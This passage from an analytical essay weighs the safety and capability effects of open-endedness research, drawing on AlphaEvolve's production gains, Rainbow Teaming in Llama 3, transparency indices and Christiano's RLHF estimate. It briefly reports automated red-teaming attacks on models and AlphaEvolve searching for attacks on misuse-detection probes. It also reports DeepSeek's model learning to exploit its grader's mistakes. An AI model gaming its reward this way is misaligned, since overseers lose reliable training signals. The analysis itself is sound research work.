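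The model is also tiny, with 124 million parameters, so many of the tricks may be useless at the frontier. At least one was useful there. Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, appeared in the third record, and developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. Tracing Muon from the contest to those models was possible because the contestants published their code and the developers disclosed what they had used.

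## What developers disclose about production systems

Developers have disclosed much less about open-endedness methods than about Muon. The most specific figures come from Google and concern AlphaEvolve.

### Google's figures for AlphaEvolve

A program called Borg assigns jobs to the machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, it can't take another job and the idle processors go to waste. Novikov and colleagues used an early version of AlphaEvolve to improve the rule by which Borg ranks the machines that could run a job. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take up, and $m$ the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve arrived at

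$$\text{score}=-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and Borg prefers machines with higher scores. The last two terms are smallest when $c=m$, so the rule favours machines whose spare capacity has the same proportions as the job. A machine on which the job would take 20% of both resources scores −2.4. One on which it would take 10% of the processors and 40% of the memory scores −4.75.

Google tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then adopted it in all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. This is good evidence because Google measured the gain after deployment, not only in a simulator.

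The other main figure concerns a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies the very large matrices used in training Gemini. It cuts them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve wrote a better rule for choosing the tile size than engineers had, using half of a collection of real matrix shapes for the search and the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

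The kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time, because making it 23% faster cut its own running time by about 19% but total training time by only 1%. Even an infinitely fast kernel could have saved no more than about 5%.

In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing Google's next generation of AI chips. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, says AlphaEvolve proposed a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that went into the silicon. The update gives no figure for the area, power or time saved. It also covers the Spanner database, compilers (which translate code into machine instructions), and the rules for what a computer drops from its cache, or fast memory.

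| Use at Google | Reported gain | Direct effect on training frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines | 0.7% of computing resources | Unknown, since most kinds of Google work share these machines |
| Gemini kernel | 23% faster | 1% less training time |
| AI chip circuits | None given | Unknown |
| Cache rules | Two days' work instead of months | Unknown |
| Spanner database | 20% fewer redundant writes to storage | Probably none |
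| Compilers | Software takes up nearly 9% less storage | Probably none |
| Safety mitigations for frontier models | None given | Not applicable |

The evidence for the safety entry is a few words at the end of a list that also includes neuroscience and microeconomics. Novikov and colleagues don't explain what the mitigations were, but they thank János Kramár, Arthur Conmy and Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect misuse. The paper reports early positive results from using AlphaEvolve to design such classifiers and to search for attacks on them. This may be the work the update refers to. If so, it is a real safety application, but Google has not published a figure comparable to the 1% for its effect on a deployed product.

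### Three to four days of progress

The 1% converts into time by the method introduced at the start. If training takes 1% less time on the same chips, the gain is $1/0.99$, or about 1.0101. If efficiency triples every year, the time needed to make that gain is

$$\Delta=\frac{\log 1.0101}{\log 3}\approx 0.0091\text{ years},$$

or 3.3 days. At the slightly slower rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, it is 3.6 days, and at tenfold a year it is about a day and a half. The kernel speedup therefore gave Google a one-time lead of three to four days, in the sense that without it, Gemini would have trained about as efficiently as it could have three or four days earlier.

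Adding the data centre gain hardly changes this. Even if every recovered machine had gone to training Gemini, the 0.7% would be worth another 2.3 days. But the data centres also run Google's search engine and other services, and the rule balances processors and memory, which may not be what limits a training run.

This calculation covers one published gain, and AlphaEvolve may have produced many. Gains multiply, so their equivalents in days add up, and twelve separate gains of 1% would be worth about 40 days. They would have to come from different parts of the system, because speeding up the same kernel further would add little. Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" in 2025 and said that each round of self-improvement took months.

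It also leaves out engineers' time. According to the white paper, AlphaEvolve cut the work of optimizing a kernel from several months to days. In a blog post published the same week, Novikov and colleagues said the work had previously taken weeks. Either would be a large saving, but Google doesn't report how many engineers were involved or what they did instead. The saved time brings the next model forward only if work on that model was waiting for the kernel. Better chips could matter more, since an improved circuit benefits every model trained on chips that include it, but there is no published figure for that benefit.

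For other reasons, the figure of three to four days overstates the contribution of open-endedness research. The 1% is a gain from the entire system, including the Gemini models that wrote the code and the hardware that tested it. The ablations in the white paper covered only two mathematical problems, so they don't show how much the program database contributed to the kernel. If the database deserved an eighth of the credit, as in the invented example at the start, its share would be about ten hours.

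People also contribute by setting up the search, which can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. If the engineers at Google needed anything like that effort, their skill also deserves some credit for the 1%, and the time saved was smaller than it looks.

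The data centre rule's connection to quality-diversity is even less certain. Google had been using the rule for more than a year by May 2025, so it was adopted within months of the announcement of FunSearch in December 2023. Novikov and colleagues credit the rule to "an early version of AlphaEvolve" but don't describe how that version stored its programs, so it may not have used anything from MAP-Elites.

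How much AlphaEvolve contributed depends on what Google would have done without it. For the data centres, Novikov and colleagues mention a deep reinforcement learning approach, which Google passed over because AlphaEvolve's rule performed better and was easier to read and debug. The counterfactual gain is therefore the difference between the two approaches, but Google has not published how much compute the other one would have recovered. For the kernel, engineers had written the previous rule by hand and could have kept improving it. If they would have found the same speedup six months later, AlphaEvolve made training 1% faster for those six months and contributed nothing to that kernel afterwards.

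The gain from a tool also depends on the starting point. In the 2026 update, the payments company Klarna reports doubling the training speed of one of its largest models with AlphaEvolve. By the formula above, that doubling is worth seven and a half months, compared with three or four days at Google. But Klarna's model is not at the frontier, and engineers had presumably spent less time optimizing its code than Gemini's. A tool can bring an ordinary company much closer to the best existing practice while barely changing what the best developers can do.

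### Rainbow Teaming in Llama 3

Meta has published the clearest disclosure on the safety side. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains how the company trained its Llama 3 models to refuse dangerous requests, mainly using examples written by people, with synthetic ones added to cover more kinds of attack. Methods for generating the synthetic examples included giving a language model carefully written instructions and examples, altering existing prompts to try new forms of attack, and using "advanced algorithms including Rainbow Teaming", which the paper says are based on MAP-Elites.

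A developer names a quality-diversity method, cites the original work by Mouret and Clune, and says the method helped produce training data for a model it released. This is better evidence of lineage than anything Google has published about the 1%. The method went from publication to that report in about five months, partly because several of its inventors worked at Meta.

But Meta does not say how many of the training examples came from Rainbow Teaming, or how safe Llama 3 would have been without them. It reports safety results only for the complete models. The laboratory result described earlier, in which the success rate of attacks fell from 92% to 0.3%, doesn't show how much Rainbow Teaming contributed to Llama 3, because it came from a small Llama 2 model that had no other source of new safety data. In Llama 3, the human examples and the other synthetic prompts may have covered many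 of the same failures.

Attribution requires both the size of a gain and a clear link to the field for the same system. We know the size of the gain from Google's kernel, but the field's share of it is unclear. Llama 3 is clearly linked to the field, but we don't know how large the resulting gain was.

### Methods that DeepSeek tried and dropped

Developers seldom describe approaches that failed. The January 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an exception, with a short section on unsuccessful attempts.

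One method DeepSeek tried was a process reward model, a second model that grades each step of a solution and not just the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a step was right. The model being trained also learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. A process reward model could still help pick the best of several finished answers, but during large-scale training the benefit didn't justify the extra computation.

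DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo had used to explore possible moves. It divided answers into parts, searched over ways of continuing them, and trained the model on what the search found. Text offers far more possible continuations at each point than a board game does, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch, which made it likely to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on a second model to judge unfinished answers, and that model was difficult to train. DeepSeek settled on a simpler way to train reasoning, in which the model writes complete answers and automatic rules check the results.

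These failures count against the broad version of the claim for open-endedness, because Hughes and colleagues class AlphaGo as open-ended, and DeepSeek, a leading developer, tried to adapt part of AlphaGo's method and gave up. They don't count against the narrow version, since DeepSeek does not mention having tried an archive of varied solutions. DeepSeek's trouble with limited branching even resembles the problem that archives are meant to solve.

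Negative results help readers estimate a method's average gain. Suppose ten developers try an archive search in training, and one gains 10% while nine gain nothing. If only the successful developer publishes, readers will think the method is worth 10%, when its average gain was 1%. Negative results also show whether other methods could have replaced the one that worked. If a developer tried three alternatives and all of them failed, going without the successful method would have reduced capabilities more than if the alternatives had worked nearly as well. DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempt at tree search therefore slightly raises the credit due to the simple recipe that replaced it.

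One team's failure is limited evidence, however, because the idea may be bad, the team may have made a mistake, or the model may have been too small. DeepSeek warns that its setbacks don't prove the methods can't work, and it gives no scores or budgets for its failed attempts.

### What developers gain by publishing

Google has good commercial reasons to publicize AlphaEvolve, which it made generally available to customers in July 2026. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) presents the system as a product and repeats the internal figures under the heading "Proven impact". Google's commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but it means that we hear about the kernel that became 23% faster and not about any kernels on which the search found nothing.

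Soon after the original AlphaEvolve announcement, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025) that the production gains were impressive but that Google had given too little information for anyone to evaluate them in depth. The team had tried more than 50 mathematical problems but stated only the 13 on which it had improved the record. Davis asked the team to state the rest and to report the human time, computing power and number of attempts behind both successes and failures. He also pointed out that AlphaEvolve has many optional settings and that finding the right ones may take a good deal of experience.

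The mathematicians have since partly answered him. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which Terence Tao co-wrote, covers 67 problems and includes disappointing results. Google's accounts of AlphaEvolve in production still list only successes.

If the 1% figure is accurate, the saving is real however many searches failed. But because publication is selective, we can't infer much from it about how much AlphaEvolve would improve the next kernel. The net benefit is also smaller than the saving, because the failed searches had a cost, which Google doesn't report.

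Disclosure is also biased in the opposite direction, because a company that discovers a much better way to train models has a strong reason to keep it secret from rivals, who could copy it. A 1% saving on a kernel written for Google's own chips is fairly safe to announce because it doesn't help anyone else much. If an archive search had generated the tasks that made a leading model good at reasoning, its developer would probably not disclose that. Published gains may therefore exaggerate how often these methods work while missing the cases where they mattered most, and we can't assume the two errors cancel out.

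### How much developers disclose in general

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the most systematic measure of disclosure, an annual index that scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average score of 40.69, down from 58 a year before. IBM scored 95, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and DeepSeek 32, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

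The fall partly reflects a harder test. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only 9 unchanged, and made several of the others stricter, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. The drop in companies' cooperation is a less ambiguous sign. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024.

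The indicators about how companies build their models matter most for attribution, and they have the lowest scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most 3 of these 34 indicators. Only IBM released code for training its model, and about half of the companies described their training stages and the purpose of each. The models that probably used the most compute came from the developers that disclosed the least about their compute use.

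Companies can also answer a question without revealing much. Asked how it acquires training data, OpenAI replied that it uses public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives this answer a score of zero. The answer would be true whether or not an open-ended search had produced some of the data.

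A company could get a perfect score without disclosing where its methods came from. It has to name any other models from which its own derives and list its training stages, but no indicator covers where an idea came from, what happened when engineers removed it, or which alternatives they rejected. DeepSeek earned no points for describing its failures. These omissions are reasonable in an index that serves people who use, regulate or are affected by AI models, but they mean the industry could become more transparent by Wan and colleagues' measure and remain almost as hard to study for our purposes.

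### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers their training methods, their main design choices and the reasons for those choices. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, includes a standard form for this documentation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code in full. Meta has not, but the Act still applies to it. Wan and colleagues note that the Act's penalties took effect in August 2026.

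A developer that trained a model on tasks from an archive search would probably have to record this as part of its training method. It wouldn't have to say who invented the method or how the model would have performed without it. Saying that it chose the technique because it improved results would explain the design choice without estimating the technique's effect. The documentation goes to regulators on request, not to the public. The main public duty is to publish a summary of the training data, and the code encourages companies to consider releasing more but doesn't require it.

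California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish its intended uses and a summary of their risk assessments, including any part played by outside evaluators. The law doesn't require them to disclose where their training methods came from. It also lets them leave out trade secrets, which could plausibly include an ablation of a valuable training recipe.

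### Evaluators inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, a few outsiders have had a much closer view than any law provides. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of the nonprofit evaluator METR had access similar to its employees'. It compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

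These evaluators could quite possibly see internal ablations at Anthropic. When METR reviewed one of the company's risk reports in 2025, it received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Project Hindsight's investigators used much the same combination of files and interviews to trace the origins of weapons. People with an employee's access could in principle trace the origins of a language model's capabilities in the same way, and they could ask engineers what they had tried first.

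Explaining capability gains isn't the job of outside evaluators, though. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes the nonprofit's work as assessing whether people could lose control of AI systems. METR takes no payment for this, which helps its independence, but it depends on companies for access. OpenAI likewise organized its earlier outside testing around particular risks, such as deception, long-running autonomous work and offensive hacking. An ablation that measures how much a safety method reduces one of these risks would fit that scope well, but one that measures how much an archive search improves coding scores would be hard to justify unless it helped to explain a danger.

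The two interests overlap where AI speeds up AI research, because evaluators worried about losing control of AI need to know how fast a company's systems are improving themselves. That could lead to a published estimate of how much AI agents speed up research. Such an estimate would still measure only the combined effect of the agents, as Google's 1% figure does for AlphaEvolve. To divide the speedup among lines of research, the evaluators would need the company to run more experiments and to let them publish results that might reveal its training recipe to competitors.

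These agreements also don't cover Google, whose AlphaEvolve is the source of the production figures that supporters of open-endedness most often rely on. The evaluators with the best access are at Anthropic and OpenAI.

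## Why the balance for open-endedness is still argued in words

Clune argues that open-ended methods help make AI safe, while Sheth and colleagues argue that these methods create dangers that researchers should deal with before deployment. Neither gives a figure for the overall balance. Researchers have developed methods for weighing a field's effect on safety against its effect on capability, but they did so for other technologies and other parts of AI.

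### The order in which technologies arrive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea of differential technological development in his book *Superintelligence*. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) advises research funders and regulators to apply the idea by delaying technologies that increase a risk and advancing those that reduce it.

In *Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter that builds on that paper, Sandberg describes several ways a technology can reduce a risk. It can modify the dangerous technology, as electronic locks did for nuclear weapons from the 1960s. It can limit the damage from outside, as quantum-resistant encryption does for quantum computers. Or it can replace the dangerous technology, as clean energy can replace fossil fuels.

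The order in which technologies arrive matters even if none can be stopped for good. Sandberg discusses the conjecture that humanity will eventually acquire every important capability unless science effectively ceases. He suggests that the New World would have escaped massive pandemics if vaccines had come before long sea voyages. Clune believes self-improving AI is inevitable, but even if he is right, whether his field is good for safety depends on what it brings forward most.

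Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. Sandberg thinks foresight is hardest for general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects, some good and some bad. Archive search is general-purpose. Rainbow Teaming uses it to reduce a risk, but the same algorithm works on almost anything a computer can vary and score. A funder who paid for better archives to improve red teaming would probably improve code evolution too.

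Sandberg adds that a technical fix is more likely to work when people can judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Red teaming falls short of this condition, since the automatic judges that scored Rainbow Teaming's attacks gave widely different success rates.

### Capability as a side effect

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) apply similar reasoning to individual research projects. A researcher who improves a model's safety score may also make the model more capable in general, which Hendrycks and Mazeika call a capabilities externality. One of their examples is training models on users' preferences, because users prefer smarter models. Greater capability can make AI safer or more dangerous, so they want safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, ideally without affecting capability.

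They recommend measuring both how much a method improves its safety metric and how much it can improve general capability. Their example is anomaly detection, or noticing that an input is unlike the training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, but some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy.

Rainbow Teaming does well on both measurements if we consider only the retrained model, which resisted nearly all the held-out attacks and lost very little ability. But Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether the method *can be used* to raise capability, and archive search can, since AlphaEvolve uses a version of it. The result therefore depends on whether "the method" means retraining on the harmful prompts or the archive search that found them. If another laboratory uses the search to write faster code, tests of the retrained model will not detect that use.

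Some researchers say they must advance capabilities to study the safety of advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many others are already advancing capabilities, so safety researchers can wait and use the results. This is a reasonable objection to building self-improving AI for the sake of safety, at least while other companies are building it. The objection is weaker if the safety problem appears only in systems nobody else is making.

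### The safetywashing test

A gain on a safety benchmark is little evidence of progress on safety if the benchmark mainly measures capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) presents a test for whether a benchmark has this problem.

1. They scored 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which gave a matrix $B$ with one row per model.
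2. They found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component, $PC_1$. The capability score of model $i$ is $(B\cdot PC_1)_i$. This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models.
3. They scored the same models on a safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two scores. This compares how the two scores rank the models, so 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse order.

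Ren and colleagues also calculated the correlation with training compute for the 21 models that had usable estimates. They count any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% | 91.6% |
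| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |

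A developer could probably raise the first four scores just by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". On the last two benchmarks, the more capable models tended to behave worse. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may differ for current ones.

Even two measures of the same property can give very different results. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure of calibration had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy among chat models. Another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5%, because it depends on more than calibration. Ren and colleagues conclude that intuition is a poor guide to which benchmarks measure something distinct from capability.

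However, the test evaluates benchmarks and can't determine which research made a model safe. It could still help with one part of the open-endedness question. Researchers could run Rainbow Teaming against dozens of models and use the share of failed attacks as a safety benchmark. A high correlation with capability would suggest that much of this safety comes with scale, so red-teaming tools would deserve less credit. If the correlation were low, such tools could deserve more credit, but researchers would still have to compare them with simpler ones.

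### Christiano's estimate for human feedback

The fullest attempt to weigh a field this way concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020.

Christiano argues for the benefits in words. He says researchers would have struggled to work on harder problems of supervising AI before somebody got the basic method working. He adds that more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use much of the same machinery. He concedes that these follow-up methods were slow to work because they needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected.

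He gives numbers for the downside. He "would wildly guess" that his involvement sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He generally expects safety researchers to have a small effect on the pace of AI progress because they are a small part of the AI workforce and aren't trying to speed it up. He also thinks that avoiding RLHF would have gained little time, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly.

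One critic in the comments thought the harm was much greater, arguing that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI and owed most of its success to RLHF. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved, that ChatGPT was much easier to use than earlier models, and that training on good example dialogues would have worked about as well as RLHF. He also thought that if credit were assigned the critic's way, the effects of all such events would add up to far more than the variation in investment they were supposed to explain.

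Christiano later pointed out that this last objection was too strong. For independent causes, the squares of the effects add up. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion, because $100\times 10^2=100^2$.

The disagreement narrowed once the critic put total investment at $200–500 billion a year. The extra $10 billion was then only 2–5% of the total, which Christiano was happy to accept. He guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks, partly because the new money was aimed more directly at general AI. The critic also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which implies that RLHF accounted for at least four to eight weeks.

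Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, soon provided something like an ablation of RLHF, but it didn't settle the argument. The chatbot behaved badly in public, and an outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The critic took this as evidence that RLHF made the difference between a viable and an unviable product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot poorly.

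A different objection was that Christiano's work on RLHF could not have been good on balance. On this view, the work was neutral if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and otherwise harmful because it advanced capabilities. Christiano answered that most science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner, and that any harm "must be quantitatively compared against positive effects". But he didn't make that comparison, because he gave no number for the positive effects.

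### Trying the calculation for open-endedness

Let $\Delta_S$ be the number of days by which open-endedness research brought safety progress forward, and $\Delta_C$ the number of days by which it brought capability forward. Let $b$ be the value of having safety progress a day earlier, and $h$ the cost of having capability a day earlier, after subtracting its benefits. The net effect is

$$N=b\,\Delta_S-h\,\Delta_C.$$

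Dividing by $b$ expresses the result in days of safety progress:

$$\frac{N}{b}=\Delta_S-r\,\Delta_C,\qquad r=\frac{h}{b}.$$

The field does more good than harm if $\Delta_S/\Delta_C$ is greater than $r$. Anyone who thinks the benefits of faster AI outweigh its dangers assigns $h$ a negative value, so for them both terms count in the field's favour. Clune's appeal to curing diseases and creating abundance suggests this view.

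The best published figure for how far open-endedness research has brought capability forward is the three to four days that Google gained from AlphaEvolve's kernel, and only an unknown part of that gain came from the archive. The true figure for the field could be close to zero if simpler searches would have done as well. It could also be months if a developer has trained a leading model on tasks from an archive search without disclosing it. To narrow the range, we would need ablations of production systems and some account of what developers would have used instead.

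Meta used Rainbow Teaming for Llama 3, and laboratory experiments show that it can find failures and help fix them. If PAIR or another method would have found much the same failures, Rainbow Teaming brought safety forward by almost no time. If useful variety would have come slowly without archives, it could have brought safety forward by months. The missing experiment is to train one copy of a model on failures found by an archive search and another on failures found by a simpler method, then attack both with a new search.

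Even that experiment wouldn't give an answer measured in days, because safety has no unit like the compute-equivalent gain. One candidate is the increase in the number of attempts an attacker needs. Before retraining, 92% of Rainbow Teaming's prompts succeeded. Afterwards, 0.3% of held-out prompts from the original search succeeded, so an attacker choosing among them at random would need about 300 times as many attempts. When the search adapted to the retrained model, 39% succeeded, so the attacker would need only 2.4 times as many. To convert either figure into time, researchers would have to agree on which attacker to assume and how fast this kind of resistance normally improves each year. They would also have to decide how much weight to give resistance to harmful prompts in overall safety.

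The exchange rate $r$ depends partly on whether safety is ahead of capabilities or behind them. Suppose all the harm comes from the time a dangerous capability exists without its safeguard. If the capability is due in month 20 and the safeguard in month 24, a field that brings the capability forward by three months and the safeguard by one extends the unprotected period from four months to six. But if the safeguard is due in month 20 and the capability in month 24, the same field does no harm, because the safeguard still arrives first. People who disagree about how far safety lags behind can therefore agree on everything the field has done and still disagree about whether it was good.

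The next table uses invented inputs to show how easily the sign changes.

| Assumption | Safety brought forward | Capability brought forward | $r$ | Net, in days of safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small effects on both | 10 days | 4 days | 1 | +6 |
| The same, but early capability is more costly | 10 days | 4 days | 5 | −10 |
| Safety tools easy to replace | 1 day | 4 days | 1 | −3 |
| Large undisclosed use in training | 10 days | 60 days | 1 | −50 |
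| The same, but safety tools hard to replace | 90 days | 60 days | 1 | +30 |

The published evidence rules out none of these rows.

If others would have quickly reinvented archives, both the safety and capability terms shrink, because the same algorithm serves both uses. Halving both terms in the first row, for example, reduces the net effect from +6 to +3 but doesn't change its sign. The sign could change if the safety uses were more or less replaceable than the capability uses, but nobody has measured whether they are.

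The size of both terms also depends on which work counts as open-endedness research. Sheth and colleagues list several definitions besides the one they adopt, including one that emphasizes evolution towards greater diversity and complexity and another that treats open-endedness as a search without a final goal. They also place current systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended ones and, for brevity, use "open-ended AI" for a broad class that includes language-model agents that only partly fit their definition. This broad usage is sensible for a warning about risks, but using it to calculate the balance would hold the field responsible for agents that its research did not help produce. Supporters make the same mistake when they claim credit for the field by counting most of reinforcement learning as open-endedness. They would also have to include RLHF, and with it the dispute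 between Christiano and his critics.

### Whether rough numbers would help

*Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a project proposal, says that nobody seems to have evaluated this trade-off thoroughly. It adds that researchers may be reasoning from a wish to continue their own work, or taking comfort from colleagues who aren't worried. It suggests that one to four people spend up to two years on the question if it looks tractable. Both concerns apply to open-endedness, some of whose most prominent advocates have founded companies on the idea.

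The RLHF exchange gives some support to the idea that rough estimates discipline judgement. Christiano originally wrote that RLHF was "just not that important" commercially, and readers interpreted the essay in very different ways. He responded much later with his guess of a few days. The argument over the $10 billion also became far more productive once the critic stated the total, because the sum had sounded outrageous but was a few percent of it.

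Such numbers can look much more solid than the guesses behind them. The critic had guessed that the major technology companies were spending $100–400 billion, but another commenter in the same exchange thought the investment figures were badly inflated and put the spending at about $50 billion. Every later step, including the estimates in weeks, depended on inputs like this, and a reader who remembers only "eight to sixteen weeks" will not know that. The danger is greater for open-endedness, because the safety side has no agreed unit and a company could choose favourable inputs and publish a positive total.

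Ranges avoid some of this false precision and can show which facts are worth finding out. Suppose, again with invented figures, that safety moved forward by 0 to 90 days and capability by 1 to 60, and that $r$ is between 0.5 and 5. The net effect is then between −300 and about +90 days.

| What we learn | Possible net effect, in days |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | −300 to +90 |
| Safety moved forward by exactly 10 days | −290 to +10 |
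| $r$ is exactly 1 | −60 to +89 |
| Capability moved forward by at most 10 days | −50 to +90 |

With these inputs, evidence from production systems would narrow the range much more than another red-teaming experiment would, though no single fact would settle whether the balance is positive or negative. A calculation like this is useful for planning research, but a single total for the field would be close to meaningless today.

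### What companies could measure

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for following how far AI automates AI research and what results. They worry that automation could speed up capability research more than safety research, since progress in safety is harder to measure. They list five of the metrics as ways to track AI progress, including the progress of safety relative to capability:

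- AI systems' scores on research tasks, compared between safety tasks and capability tasks.
- Controlled comparisons of people, AI systems and mixed teams on both kinds of task.
- The yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.
- Surveys that ask staff how much AI speeds up their work, compared between, say, safety and pretraining teams.
- The number of researchers on each team and how widely their performance varies.

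Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start with the task scores and the surveys, which are the easiest to carry out. Both would measure how much AI helps researchers, which is not quite the same as how much safer or more capable the resulting systems are. A safety team could double its output and still fall behind if its problem became harder. Surveys are also less reliable because people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

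None of the five measures, as they stand, would isolate open-endedness. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the compute measure can't separate better algorithms from better data or larger training runs, so it can't separate archive search from everything else. A survey about "AI tools" would group AlphaEvolve with ordinary coding assistants.

A company could adapt the controlled comparisons, though. It could give safety researchers and capability researchers the same search tools, randomly assign some projects an archive search and others a simpler search with an equal budget, and compare the results. That would show whether archives currently help one side more than the other, which is close to the ratio $\Delta_S/\Delta_C$ required for the calculation. It would miss any earlier contributions from the field, and the company would still have to decide how to compare a safety result with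 a capability result.

Publication would be another obstacle. For sensitive metrics, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. These totals could show whether safety research is keeping up, but not how much any single method contributed.
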